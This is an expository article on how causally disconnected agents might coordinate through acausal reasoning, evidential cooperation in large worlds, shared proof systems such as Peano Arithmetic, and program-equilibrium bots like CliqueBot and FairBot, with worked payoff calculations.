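# Acausal Reasoning and Shared Proof Systems as a Means of Coordination Between Distant Agents

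## The problem of coordinating without contact

Suppose two civilisations are so far apart that no signal, even at the speed of light, will ever pass between them. Each can still do something that the other values. The first wants living planets left wild, wherever they are, and the second wants theorems proved, no matter by whom. The first could set some idle machines to proving theorems with little sacrifice, and the second could leave a few living planets alone. Each would gain by its own standards if both did so, but neither will ever find out whether the other did.

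Two such civilisations are distant agents, meaning that they cannot send each other messages, observe each other or affect each other in any way. Decision theorists, game theorists and logicians have developed two ideas that might let distant agents coordinate. One is acausal reasoning, in which an agent considers what its choice implies about another agent's choice, even though neither choice causes the other. The other is a shared proof system, which each agent uses to prove theorems about what the other will do.

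*Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* (2023) starts from the premise that the universe is probably very large or infinite and contains vast numbers of civilisations in regions with no causal connection to one another. If those civilisations have different goals, some of them could gain by trading favours, provided that something could keep the participants to the trade.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma

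The standard model of the difficulty is the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma. Melvin Dresher and Merrill Flood of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, discovered it in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker gave it its name, as Hofstadter (1983), in *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation*, recounts. Two players each choose once, without knowing the other's choice, whether to cooperate or to defect. Let cooperating cost a player 1 and give the other player 3. The player who picks the row then receives:

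| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1 |
| **Defect** | 3 | 0 |

A payoff here measures how good the whole outcome is by a player's own standards, so a civilisation can gain from an event in a place it will never see.

If the other player cooperates, defecting brings 3 and cooperating brings 2. If the other player defects, defecting brings 0 and cooperating brings −1. Defection is better by 1 either way, since a defector avoids the loss from helping without changing whether they receive help. Game theorists say that defection dominates. Howard (1988), in *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, gives two further arguments for defecting that also apply to these payoffs. Defecting is the cautious choice, because a defector never gets less than 0. Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only pair of strategies where neither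 player gains by switching alone. Howard regards dominance as the most powerful of the three arguments.

Two players who follow this advice end with 0 each. Two players who ignore it end with 2 each.

The dominance argument compares payoffs within one column at a time, holding the other player's choice fixed while varying the player's own. This is uncontroversial when the players are strangers who reason in unrelated ways. It is disputed when both choices come from the same reasoning, or when one player can work out what the other will do.

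### What distance takes away

People often escape dilemmas of this kind, mostly by means that depend on contact. The best known is repetition, which lets each player reward or punish the other's earlier moves, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* entry explains. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran computer tournaments around 1980 in which programs played each other repeatedly, 200 times in the first round. A strategy called Tit-for-Tat, which cooperates in the first game and then copies the opponent's previous move, was highly successful. Distant agents can't use this strategy because they can't see each other's moves. If two civilisations faced a thousand dilemmas without ever seeing a result, they would in effect be playing a thousand one-shot games.

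Reputation fails for a similar reason. It replaces a player's own memory with reports from third parties, and no third party can carry a report between regions that no signal connects. *Math for AI safety* (Levine, 2026) lists contracts, treaties and audits among the costly devices that people use to make commitments credible. These fail too, because each requires somebody (a court, an ally, an inspector) who can reach the party that breaks its word or at least see what it did.

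Distant agents also cannot exchange messages. Messages would let them settle on one of several possible bargains, agree on a language, or share full descriptions of how they make decisions. Messages alone would not resolve the dilemma, though, because a player who has promised to cooperate still gains 1 by defecting.

Howard observes that biologists explain cooperation between potential rivals in two cases, when an animal recognises a close relative and when it recognises a partner from earlier rounds. Both depend on recognising something about the other player, which an agent out of contact cannot do by observation. It can learn about its partner only by reasoning.

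### Similarity, simulation and proof

Such an agent might still expect cooperation on grounds of similarity, simulation or proof.

Coordinating through similarity requires an agent to know the least. If the other agent reasons as it does, its own conclusion is evidence of the other's, and it need not know how either of them reaches it. But it needs good reason to believe that they reason alike about the decision at hand, since two civilisations may agree on all of physics and still reason differently about doing favours for strangers.

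Simulation requires detailed knowledge of the other agent's decision procedure, which an agent can then run to see the result. Howard points out that if both agents do this, each simulates the other simulating it, and neither ever finishes computing.

Proof also starts from a description of the other's procedure, but an agent can reason about a procedure without running it. A short proof establishes that the sum of any two even numbers is even, without anyone having to add up every pair. Similarly, a proof can establish that a program will cooperate, however long the program takes to run. Two agents that each look for a proof about the other avoid the regress that two simulators fall into because of Löb's theorem, a result of mathematical logic. Levine describes programs that cooperate on this basis without checking that they are copies of one another.

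Levine's survey of cooperating programs has nearly the same three families, but with strict identity of program text in place of similarity. Reasoning by proof requires more information than reasoning by similarity, because the agent needs a precise description of its partner. But the conclusion is certain as long as the description is right and the proof system can be trusted.

### Proof systems and Peano Arithmetic

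A proof system consists of a formal language, a list of axioms written in it, and rules for deriving new statements from old ones. A proof is a finite list of statements, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier statements by a rule. Finding a proof can be arbitrarily hard, but a machine can check one by testing each line. Two machines that apply the same rules will always agree on whether a given text is a proof.

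Peano Arithmetic, or PA, is the standard set of axioms for the natural numbers 0, 1, 2 and so on. Its language has a symbol 0 and a symbol S for "the next number after", so that S0 is 1 and SS0 is 2. Two of its axioms, *x* + 0 = *x* and *x* + S*y* = S(*x* + *y*), define addition. The proof that 1 + 1 = 2 takes three steps. The second axiom gives S0 + S0 = S(S0 + 0), the first gives S0 + 0 = S0, and substituting gives S0 + S0 = SS0. Other axioms cover multiplication and the basic properties of S. PA also has a principle of induction, by which a property holds of every number if it holds of 0 and holds of S*n* whenever it holds of *n*.

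The language of PA has no symbols for programs or cooperation, but it can describe them through Gödel coding, the logician Kurt Gödel's method for turning texts into numbers. Each symbol gets a number, say 1 for "0" and 3 for "=", so the text "0=0" becomes the sequence 1, 3, 1. Using these as exponents of the first three primes and multiplying gives 2¹ × 3³ × 5¹ = 270. Every whole number above 1 breaks down into primes in exactly one way, so anyone with the number 270 and the table of symbols can recover the text. A proof is a longer text, so it gets a number too. The claim "this list of lines is a valid proof of that statement" then becomes a claim about two numbers, which the language of PA can express with addition and multiplication.

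Logicians write □φ for the arithmetical sentence that some number codes a proof of φ in Peano arithmetic (PA). Levine stresses the difference between this sentence and the remark that PA proves φ, which a person makes from outside the system. Because □φ is a sentence inside the system, it can appear as a line in a PA proof. PA therefore has theorems about what PA can prove, and those theorems stop the regress between two agents that each look for a proof about the other.

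Programs can be encoded in arithmetic the same way. A program is a text, so it has a number. A finished run is a finite sequence of machine states, so it has a number too. "Program *p*, given program *q* to read, outputs *cooperate*" becomes the statement that some number codes a run of *p* on *q* that ends in that output. If *p* does stop and cooperate, PA can prove it, because the record of the run can be turned into a proof. For some programs that never stop, however, PA has no proof that they run for ever.

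A mechanical check can show that a proof follows a system's rules, but not that the system is sound, meaning that it proves only true statements. If the axiom "every program cooperates" were added to PA, a checker would accept a one-line proof that a defector cooperates. An agent that acted on that proof would lose 1 and gain nothing. Hardly any mathematician doubts that PA is sound, but this is an assumption that PA itself cannot prove. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, PA cannot prove even its own consistency unless it is inconsistent. Levine's claim that a proof-searching program never cooperates with a defector therefore assumes that PA proves only true facts about what the programs in question output.

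### Why a computation has the same result everywhere

The output of a program depends on its text and its input. It doesn't matter where or when a machine runs the program, as long as the machine follows the instructions. Hofstadter (1985), in *Metamagical Themas*, gives the example of a schoolgirl in New Hampshire and a schoolboy in California who each divide 507 by 13. Both will get 39, though neither influenced the other. The same holds for a division carried out in another galaxy or five billion years from now.

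Proof is a candidate for coordination at a distance because each side can derive the same theorem without contact. If one civilisation proves that program *p* cooperates when it reads program *q*, the theorem is true of every faithful run of *p* on *q*, including runs that civilisation could never observe. Ordinary evidence about a faraway place is out of date by the time it arrives, and from beyond a certain distance none arrives. There is also some reason to think that the notion of a program is not specific to humans, because mathematicians have proposed many very different definitions of computation since the 1930s, and the standard ones all define the same class of computable functions.

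The premise establishes what program *p* does, but not whether the other civilisation runs *p*. A colony ship might leave home with an exact copy of its parent civilisation's decision procedures. On the day of departure, each side could compute what the other would do in a given case. A million years later, both may have changed their procedures, and the calculation, though still correct about the original procedures, may no longer predict what either side would do.

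### Two lines of thought

Howard traces the idea that similar reasoners will make the same choice in a prisoner's dilemma to the game theorist Anatol Rapoport, who proposed it in 1966 but did not argue for it strongly. Hofstadter argued for it more forcefully in a June 1983 magazine column, using the term "superrational" for players who take into account that the others reason as they do. He also tested the idea by writing to twenty friends and asking each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect), without consulting anyone, as a single move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, mutual cooperation paid $3 each and mutual defection $1 each, while a lone defector earned $5 and a lone cooperator nothing. Hofstadter expected a majority to cooperate, but fourteen defected and earned $43 each, while the six cooperators earned $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have earned $57.

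This is weak evidence against the idea, because the friends had no assurance that the others would follow the same argument. It is hardly evidence for the idea either, since one of the six said that he simply did not want an international journal to record him as a defector.

Later writers extended the idea under the name of acausal trade. In their version, the partners need not be alike or want the same things, and each may know of the other only as a probable inhabitant of a large universe. *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* is part of this literature and cites Hofstadter's essay and 2017 work by Caspar Oesterheld.

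The other line of work replaced minds with programs. Game theorists usually assume that players know each other to be rational, but Howard objected that this is unclear until "rational" is defined. Following the economist Ken Binmore, who had imagined players with their Gödel numbers written on their foreheads, Howard assumed that each player can read the other's algorithm. He then wrote a short BASIC program that recognises a copy of itself, which is enough for two copies to cooperate safely. As his paper went to press, he learned that R. P. McAfee had reached the same result in an unpublished article of 1984. The economist Ariel Rubinstein extended the construction to other two-player games in the 1990s. Tennenholtz's *Program Equilibrium* (2004) named the field's central concept, a set of programs such that no player gains by submitting a different one. Barász, Christiano and colleagues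 introduced the use of proofs with FairBot, a program that cooperates if and only if it finds a proof that its opponent cooperates with it. According to *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026), the attraction of readable code is that it lets players make their cooperation depend on verifiable properties of each other's programs.

Neither line of work covers the two civilisations. Superrational players need no contact, but they must be alike, and neither can check that they are. Programs such as FairBot can differ considerably from their partners, but someone has to give each program the other's source code. Tennenholtz assumes a computer that runs all the programs and a programming language agreed on in advance. Distant agents have no such computer and no opportunity to agree on anything beforehand, including axioms. The remaining questions are whether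 capable agents, each working alone, could arrive at a shared proof system and use it to reach an agreement, and how either would know that it had worked, since no report will ever come back.

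## Evidence that one choice gives about another

If two agents reason alike, each one's choice is evidence about what the other does, even if they never communicate. An agent that decides to cooperate should think it more likely that its partner cooperates too, just as someone who finds a fault in one pocket calculator should suspect the same fault in another of the same make. An agent reasons acausally when it lets such evidence guide its choice.

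"Likelier" here describes what the agent has reason to believe, which can differ from any pattern in past data. Oesterheld (2017) points out in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that if two similar agents always made the same choice, a statistical record would show no correlation between them, because neither agent's choice would vary.

### The link and its threshold

Expecting the other agent to cooperate is not by itself a reason to cooperate. Suppose an agent studies a distant civilisation's likely history and concludes that it is 90 per cent likely to cooperate. If that probability is the same whichever choice the agent makes, cooperating brings 3 × 0.9 − 1 = 1.7 on average and defecting brings 2.7. The agent should therefore defect, and the same is true for any other fixed probability.

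Precommitment, by contrast, works through ordinary causes. In one of Oesterheld's examples, a perfectly reliable being announces that it will copy a player tonight and make the copies play a game of this kind tomorrow, and it gives the player a self-hypnosis manual. Even a player who considers only what its choices cause should use the manual to bind itself to cooperate, since every copy will inherit the commitment. This doesn't help with partners who aren't copied from the player after it commits. The parent civilisation of a colony ship could bind both branches before departure, but two civilisations with no common past never had that opportunity.

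Let *p* be the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent cooperates, and *q* the probability that the other cooperates given that the agent defects. The agent's expected payoff is 2*p* − (1 − *p*) = 3*p* − 1 if it cooperates and 3*q* if it defects. Acausal reasoning therefore favours cooperation when 3*p* − 1 > 3*q*, which means that the link between the two choices, *p* − *q*, is greater than 1/3.

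In the symmetric case, the other agent matches one's choice with the same probability *m* whether one cooperates or defects. Then *p* = *m* and *q* = 1 − *m*, so the link is 2*m* − 1, which exceeds 1/3 when *m* exceeds 2/3. At *m* = 0.6, the expected payoff is 0.8 for cooperating and 1.2 for defecting. At *m* = 0.7, it is 1.1 for cooperating and 0.9 for defecting. At *m* = 0.5, the link is zero because the other agent is equally likely to cooperate whichever choice one makes.

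### Playing against an exact copy

If the partner is an exact copy of the agent, in identical surroundings, and both decide deterministically, the link between their choices is 1, the largest possible value. Decision theorists still disagree about what the agent should do, because they disagree about which probabilities it should use to compare its options.

Under causal decision theory, an agent rates each act by what the act would bring about. It cannot affect its copy, so it uses the same probability *x* that the copy cooperates for both acts. Under evidential decision theory, it uses the probability conditional on each act, which here is 1 if it cooperates and 0 if it defects. Functional decision theory, which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares set out in 2017, has the agent choose as if it were fixing the output of its decision procedure wherever that procedure runs. The copy runs the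 same procedure, so the two outputs agree. An updateless agent picks the policy, or rule for how to act on what it learns, that looked best before it learned anything. It reaches the same answer as functional decision theory when it faces a copy and has nothing to learn.

| Theory | Value of cooperating | Value of defecting | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 3*x* − 1 | 3*x* | Defect |
| Evidential | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |
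| Functional or updateless | 2 | 0 | Cooperate |

Some proposed agents in the functional decision theory family choose by searching for proofs about their own actions. The theory has no agreed rule for when a merely similar agent counts as running the same procedure. Evidential decision theory handles partial similarity more easily, because it uses the probability of the other agent's choice given each of one's own, and these probabilities can take any value.

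### The causal theorist's objection

A causal decision theorist can grant every fact about the copy, including that agents who cooperate will turn out to have cooperating partners, and still object that an agent should choose acts for what they bring about. Cooperating would be good news about the copy's choice, but it cannot change that choice, and defecting is better by 1 whichever choice the copy makes. A friend who could see the copy's answer and wanted only for the agent to do well would hope that the agent defects, whatever the answer was. The agent knows this in advance, so being unable to see the answer gives it no reason to cooperate.

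A medical example that Oesterheld takes from Yudkowsky illustrates the objection. In it, 90 per cent of people who chew gum die of throat abscesses before 50, compared with 10 per cent of those who don't. A second study then finds a gene that causes both the abscesses and a taste for gum. Among carriers of the gene, 89 per cent of chewers and 99 per cent of non-chewers die this way. Among people without it, the figures are 8 and 11 per cent. Chewing gum therefore lowers the risk in both groups, even though it is a sign of the gene. Someone who refused gum to avoid evidence that they carry the gene would be harming themselves, and a causal theorist thinks that an agent who cooperates with its copy makes the same mistake.

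Oesterheld has two replies. The first is that the people in the study presumably chewed because they felt like it, so the gene worked through a craving. Someone who decides by weighing up the study has a different reason for the choice, which therefore reveals little about the gene. Similarly, wet grass is no sign of rain to someone who knows the sprinkler was on. The second reply is that the gene influences the decision from outside, whereas the copies' choices agree because they result from one computation. An agent can therefore consistently ignore correlations of the medical kind and heed those between copies, as agents following functional decision theory do.

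These replies answer the objection that acausal reasoning forbids chewing gum, but not the central objection, that the agent can't control its copy's choice, however the correlation arises. Defenders of acausal reasoning usually respond that pairs of copies get 2 each when they reason acausally and 0 each when they reason causally. The causal theorist replies that the two groups faced different opportunities. A player whose partner cooperated could have got 3 by defecting but got 2 by cooperating, while a player whose partner defected could have got only 0 or −1, and got 0. On this view, it is an advantage to be the sort of agent whose copy cooperates, but it is still a mistake to cooperate.

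Newcomb's problem is a standard test case for this dispute. A player can take a closed box alone or take it together with a second box holding a thousand dollars. A reliable predictor has put a million dollars in the closed box only if it predicted that the player would leave the second box behind. In a survey of professional philosophers that Oesterheld cites, about 30 per cent would take both boxes, as causal decision theory recommends, and about 20 per cent would take only the closed one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. No astronomical discovery would settle the dispute, so two civilisations could agree on every fact about each other and still disagree about whether to cooperate. An agent that reasons acausally gains nothing by cooperating with a partner it knows to be a causal decision theorist, because that partner will defect anyway.

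### From copies to similar reasoners

Exact copies are rare, and Hofstadter intended superrationality for players who are not copies. A superrational player cooperates because the other players reason the same way. Oesterheld distinguishes two arguments for superrationality.

The argument for cooperation from common rationality works only among players who already accept acausal reasoning. In this argument, every player knows that all the players are rational and supposes that only one of the two choices is rational, so each expects everyone to choose alike. Universal cooperation is better than universal defection, so they conclude that cooperation is the rational choice. A causal decision theorist also expects rational players to choose alike, but expects them all to defect. If she found herself cooperating, she would conclude that she had been irrational and would learn nothing about the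 others.

The other argument, which Oesterheld thinks is more rigorous, requires only that the agents' decision procedures be similar. One agent's choice gives weaker evidence about the other's as the two become less alike, but only to the extent that the differences affect their reasoning. Two near-copies may have different childhood memories or different skill at basketball and still think about the dilemma in the same way. Oesterheld doubts that people are often similar enough for this to matter on Earth, where other evidence about what people will do usually far outweighs the evidence from one's own choice. He applies the argument to places about which we lack that other evidence.

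### Cooperation across a large universe

His argument, which later writers call evidential cooperation in large worlds, can be put in four premises:

1. The universe is so large that it contains a great many agents beyond one another's reach.
2. Some of them think about such choices in much the same way.
3. Their aims differ, and each can sometimes serve the others' aims cheaply.
4. An agent's choice is evidence about the choices of those who reason like it.

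If all four hold, an agent that serves the aims of distant agents has reason to expect that more agents elsewhere are serving its own. Oesterheld imagines an agent that wants only to reduce suffering, in a region where little suffering remains. It can gain 1 more unit by its own standards or produce 100 units for agents who care about art, science and happy lives. A distant agent who cares about art has run short of interesting things to make but could easily relieve a great deal of suffering. If each helps the other, both achieve more of what they value.

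The argument needs only a universe with enough agents in it, and whether ours is large enough is a question for physics. Whether any particular partner exists is a separate doubt. A more awkward objection is that the universe may be infinite. If it already contains infinitely many agents who help, adding more leaves the total infinite, so the totals no longer seem to show whether cooperating is better than defecting. The usual reply is that anyone who adds up value across an infinite universe has this problem, even when judging an everyday act of kindness. That is fair, but it doesn't solve the problem.

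Oesterheld accepts that most agents will never have thought about superrationality, but argues that the number who reason similarly to oneself may still be enormous. He supposes, for illustration, that 99.99 per cent of agents have no link with oneself, which could still leave a billion who do. If one's cooperation raises the probability that each of these cooperates by 1 percentage point, one can expect 10 million more cooperators. If the effects on different agents are largely independent, a great many more will almost certainly cooperate. If the effects are perfectly correlated, the expected number is the same, but there is only a 1 per cent chance of influencing everyone and otherwise no one is influenced.

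The requirement that aims differ is harder to meet than it looks, because the agents whose choices most resemble one's own are close copies, which mostly want the same things and so have little to trade. Oesterheld replies that a decision method doesn't determine an agent's aims. Two agents can both follow evidential decision theory while one wants wilderness and the other wants theorems. This makes it plausible that some agents reason similarly but have different aims, though the argument doesn't show how strongly their choices are linked compared with those of agents who want the same things.

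A causal theorist can accept the last premise and still see no reason to cooperate, because the choice gives evidence about distant agents without affecting them. Someone who does act on such evidence might worry that their cooperation is sometimes a sign that some distant agents will defect. Oesterheld answers that learning that a randomly chosen agent had cooperated would raise one's estimate of how many others do. There is also a limit to how negatively the choices in a group can be correlated. If A always does the opposite of B, and B the opposite of C, then A and C always agree. For *n* agents, the average covariance between pairs (a measure of how far two choices vary together) cannot fall below −1/(4(*n* − 1)), but it can be as high as 1/4. He offers this last point tentatively, since it doesn't show that any particular agent's correlations with others are positive.

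### What a formal model adds

Johannes Treutlein's *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds* formalises the argument as a game. Each agent has a type, which consists of its aims and circumstances. It knows its own type and assigns a probability to each type another agent might have. Treutlein assumes that value adds up across regions, so the worth of an event in one place does not depend on events elsewhere. This assumption fails for some aims. For example, it would fail for the civilisation that wants theorems proved if a second proof of the same theorem were worth nothing to it.

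An agent's expected payoff is then what it produces for its own aims, plus what each of the others produces for those aims, weighted by the probability of each type. The Prisoner's Dilemma used so far shows what this implies. Suppose there are *n* other agents. Half share the agent's aims and half have other aims, and every cooperator costs its own side's aims 1 and gives the other side's aims 3. Let *s* be the agent's link with those who share its aims and *d* its link with those who do not. If it cooperates instead of defecting, its aims gain

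−1 − (*n*/2)*s* + (3*n*/2)*d*.

The first term is the agent's own sacrifice. The second is easy to overlook. Like-minded agents make the same sacrifice, which also sets back the aims they share with the agent. The third is what the other side gives in return.

Treutlein considers a case where agents with the same aims always act alike, so *s* = 1. With the payoffs above, *d* must then exceed 1/3 + 2/(3*n*). With one other agent, *d* would have to exceed 1, which is impossible. With ten others the threshold is 0.4, and it approaches 1/3 as *n* grows. Treutlein's own payoffs differ slightly but give the same pattern. With one other agent, cooperating brings at most 4, while defecting brings at least 4.5. With ten others, cooperating can bring 22, against 18 for defecting.

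Weak links are enough if they are equally weak on both sides. If *s* and *d* are both 0.01, cooperating is worthwhile once there are more than 100 other agents. It is never worthwhile with *s* = 1 and *d* = 0.01, however large the universe is. When there are many agents, the agent's own sacrifice hardly matters, and cooperating is worthwhile only if *d* is more than a third of *s*. Oesterheld's billion weakly linked agents therefore strengthen the case for cooperating only if agents who share one's aims are not much more strongly linked to oneself than other agents are.

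Large numbers of agents also don't lower the threshold for cooperating if every agent has a different aim. Suppose each cooperator gives 3 to one other agent chosen at random. A universe with a billion times more helpers also has a billion times more agents waiting for help, so the threshold is again a link of 1/3. Treutlein leaves open what happens in his model when there are as many types as agents.

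He describes stable outcomes using the philosopher Wolfgang Spohn's dependency equilibrium. This is a single probability distribution over everyone's choices in which each choice that anyone might make does at least as well as the alternatives, given what it implies about the others' choices. If everyone is certain to cooperate, probabilities conditional on defecting are undefined, so certainty is treated as a limit. If both players cooperate together with probability 1 − 1/*r* and defect together with probability 1/*r*, a cooperator expects 2 and a defector expects 0 for every *r*. Mutual cooperation is therefore an equilibrium in the limit as *r* grows.

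Mutual defection is also a dependency equilibrium, since every Nash equilibrium is one. Treutlein proves that any definite plan at least as good for everyone as a Nash equilibrium is a dependency equilibrium too, and that only Nash equilibria remain if the players' choices are independent. Cooperation is therefore consistent with evidential reasoning where the players' choices are linked, but the model takes that link as given. Estimating the link is difficult because each agent must predict a similar reasoner that is also trying to predict it. Treutlein notes that such an agent can't settle its beliefs first and then choose based on them.

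He also examines how the gains shrink when agents expect others to resemble themselves. The table shows the gain over acting alone for two equally common types. The figures are calculated from his formulas, using one standard rule for dividing the benefits. With square-root returns, four times the resources produce twice the value. With logarithmic returns, each doubling of resources adds the same amount of value, and the figures assume a billion units of resources.

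| Probability that another agent has the other aims | Gain, square-root returns | Gain, logarithmic returns |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 41% | 93% |
| 1/4 | 5% | 30% |
| 1/10 | 0.6% | 9% |

In the square-root case, an agent that thinks nine in ten others share its aims has almost no reason to cooperate. Gains shrink less where the returns on an agent's own projects soon diminish steeply. All these figures depend on the assumption that the agents' beliefs derive from a common starting point, and Treutlein warns that dropping it could reduce the gains further or invalidate the analysis.

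### Different aims, known choices and unlike agents

An agent's choice can be evidence about a near-copy's choice even if the two have different aims, for instance if the agent values wilderness and the near-copy values theorems. This can hold if both follow the same reasoning and differ only in the goal they apply it to. Each can then reason that the other faces the same problem with the roles reversed. *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two nationalists in different countries who both believe "my country right or wrong", and so think alike but want different things. The choice stops being evidence if the difference in aims changes the reasoning itself, for instance if one side's values forbid favours to strangers.

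An agent also cannot exploit its similarity to others by making an exception for itself. Oesterheld imagines a player called Dennis who decides that the rational policy is for everyone to cooperate except people named Dennis. The same reasoning would lead a player named Dana to make an exception for Dana, so Dennis's choice is evidence that the others will defect. An agent that acts for a particular reason learns nothing from its choice about agents who don't share that reason. Someone who cooperates on superrational grounds with nineteen people who reject superrationality should not expect them to cooperate in return. When two agents' circumstances differ, it may be unclear which of the other's options corresponds to one's own, and this becomes a problem when they have to divide the gains.

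If an agent already knows its partner's choice, its own decision gives it no further evidence about that choice. An evidential decision theorist then defects, just as a causal one does. Oesterheld illustrates this with a postal worker who reads the players' cards and has become almost perfect at forecasting their answers. The postal worker tells a player who meant to cooperate that 18 of the 19 others will defect. The player switches to defection, and so do others who hear similar forecasts. Even if everyone had heard that all the others would cooperate, each would still have gained by defecting. The information would benefit a player who was the only one to receive it, but it ruins cooperation when everyone receives it.

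An updateless agent avoids this result by following the policy it would have chosen before hearing the forecast. Against a copy that hears the same forecast, a policy of cooperating regardless brings 2 and one of defecting regardless brings 0. But the agent must sometimes accept a sure loss for the sake of a possibility that it knows did not happen. In a standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a coin and pays $10,000 on heads to anyone who would have handed over $100 on tails. Being willing to pay is worth $4,950 on average before the toss, but once the coin has landed tails, paying only loses $100. Oesterheld defends paying on the grounds that one would have committed to it beforehand, but a critic can reply that the agent never did. The question also matters for distant agents, because one that computed its partner's choice from an exact description would be in the same position as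 the player at the post office.

Agents that are not alike need something else to link their choices. Armstrong imagines a mystical brand, X, that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. Two bearers can differ in every other way. A bearer of X need not cooperate with a bearer of a different brand, Y. A causal decision theorist would refuse the brand if offered it, but a common ancestor of all the agents would want each of them to take every brand available.

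No such brands exist, but Armstrong argues that an agent able to bind itself can get the same effect through what he calls a self-confirming linking. A linking is a restriction on the pairs of choices that two agents could make, and it is self-confirming if both agents, believing it, make choices that fit it. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, "We shall choose alike" is self-confirming, because each agent compares 2 for cooperating with 0 for defecting, and both cooperate. "We shall choose differently" is not, because each compares −1 for cooperating with 3 for defecting, so both defect and the belief turns out false. A linking can also be partial. Two buyers whose valuations of a coupon may differ by 5 pence can correctly believe that they will decide alike at every price outside a 5-pence band.

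Armstrong presents this as a practical way to secure gains and does not claim that it is the ideal theory of rational choice. He also observes that causal decision theory can be seen as accepting its own linking, roughly that the other agent will choose as if the two decisions were independent. Two agents who hold that belief both defect, so it is as self-confirming as the cooperative belief. Each distant agent would have to adopt the cooperative belief while assuming that the other had too, and an agent that assumed this wrongly would lose 1 without ever finding out.

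## Programs that read each other's code

If an agent cooperates because it believes its choice is linked to its partner's, it has to trust that the link exists. Game theorists found that two players need much less trust if they choose programs instead of moves and each program can read the other before it acts.

### The program game

In a program game, each player submits a program, and a referee's computer runs each program with the text of the other as its input. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each program outputs "cooperate" or "defect", and the players receive the payoffs for those two outputs. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the program game, meaning that neither player would get more by submitting a different program while the other player's program stays the same.

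The definition needs a rule for programs that never stop. Oesterheld (2022), in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria*, suggests counting an endless run as a defection. Other writers allow only programs that are sure to stop. Programs may also draw random numbers, in which case the payoffs are averages. Many programs need to refer to their own text, which the referee can supply as a second input. Otherwise, a programmer can write a program that reproduces its own text, called a quine.

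No program is dominant in the program game, unlike defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The best reply to a program that always cooperates is to defect, which earns 3. The best reply to a program that cooperates only if its opponent's code matches a particular text is to submit that text, which earns 2, while a program that always defects gets 0.

The dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists also matters little here. The other program reads the text a player submits, so the player's choice of text has an ordinary causal effect on what that program does. A causal decision theorist can therefore submit a cooperative program without changing her views about copies. In *Foundations of Cooperative AI*, Conitzer and Oesterheld (2023) point out that this analysis takes the standpoint of the people who write the programs and does not explain how an agent whose own code is open to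 view should reason or learn.

### CliqueBot

Howard wrote in BASIC the kind of program that later writers called CliqueBot. It cooperates if the other program's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise.

Two players who both submit CliqueBot get 2 each. If one switches to any other text, the remaining CliqueBot defects, and the player who switched gets 0 by defecting or −1 by cooperating. Neither player gains by switching, so the pair is a program equilibrium. CliqueBot is also unexploitable, meaning it never cooperates with an opponent that defects against it.

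If one player adds a space at the end of a line, the program still works the same way, but the two texts are no longer identical. Each program finds a mismatch and defects, so both players get 0. Levine calls CliqueBot "a poor citizen" because it also defects against a faithful translation of itself into another programming language.

A programmer could have the program strip out spaces and comments before comparing, but this handles only the differences the programmer thought of. It can't be extended to a test of whether two programs always behave alike, because Rice's theorem implies that no program can decide this for every pair.

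Players with different aims may be unable to use programs with identical code. Conitzer and Oesterheld imagine two charitable funds, each managed by an AI system. Both care about global warming, but each cares somewhat more about cleaning up the streets of its own town. The funds face a Prisoner's Dilemma, and each AI system may well contain code written for its own fund's causes. Similarly, the programs that act for a civilisation that wants wilderness and one that wants theorems would differ if those aims were written into them.

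### The folk theorem

Programs that compare texts can support many outcomes besides mutual cooperation. Tennenholtz proved which outcomes are possible, and *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) restates his theorem. A combination of payoffs can arise in a program equilibrium if and only if it is feasible and individually rational. It is feasible if the players can produce it on average by choosing their actions independently, possibly at random. It is individually rational if each player gets at least their minimax payoff, which is the lowest payoff the others can force on a player who responds as well as possible. Game theorists call this a folk theorem, after similar results about repeated games.

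In the Prisoner's Dilemma used here the minimax payoff is 0, because a player whose partner defects can always defect too. Suppose that the first player cooperates with probability *a* and the second with probability *b*. The first expects 3*b* − *a* and the second expects 3*a* − *b*. The theorem covers every *a* and *b* for which neither figure is negative. Some examples:

| First player cooperates | Second player cooperates | First player gets | Second player gets |
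|---|---|---|---|
| Always | Always | 2 | 2 |
| Always | Half the time | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Always | A third of the time | 0 | 2.67 |
| Half the time | Always | 2.5 | 0.5 |
| Never | Never | 0 | 0 |

One way to build the second row is for both players to submit the same text except for a label at the top, "first" or "second". Each program checks whether the other text is the same apart from the label. If it is, the program labelled "first" cooperates, and the one labelled "second" tosses a coin to decide whether to cooperate. Otherwise, the program defects. The first player gets only 0.5 from this unequal arrangement but would get at most 0 by submitting anything else.

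The theorem doesn't determine which of these deals the players will reach. If one player submits the program for the first row and the other submits the one for the second, the texts don't match and both get 0. Conitzer and Oesterheld describe the same difficulty for repeated games, where folk theorems also allow a vast number of equilibria. Players who can talk can agree on a row and a text beforehand. Mutual defection is also an equilibrium, so readable code doesn't guarantee cooperation even though it makes it possible.

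### Running the other program

A player needs to know how the other program behaves, and one way to find out is to run it. A simple program could run its opponent, with the simple program's own source code as the input, and then copy the result. It would cooperate with a program that always cooperates and defect against one that always defects. As Howard pointed out, it would never finish when playing against itself, because each run starts another.

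A time limit would stop the chain, but then the program needs a default for when a simulation times out. If the default is to defect, two such programs defect against each other. If the default is to cooperate, an opponent can idle until the simulation times out and then defect.

Oesterheld (2019), in *Robust program equilibrium*, solves the problem with randomness. His program, grounded FairBot, cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise, it simulates how its opponent would play against it and copies that move.

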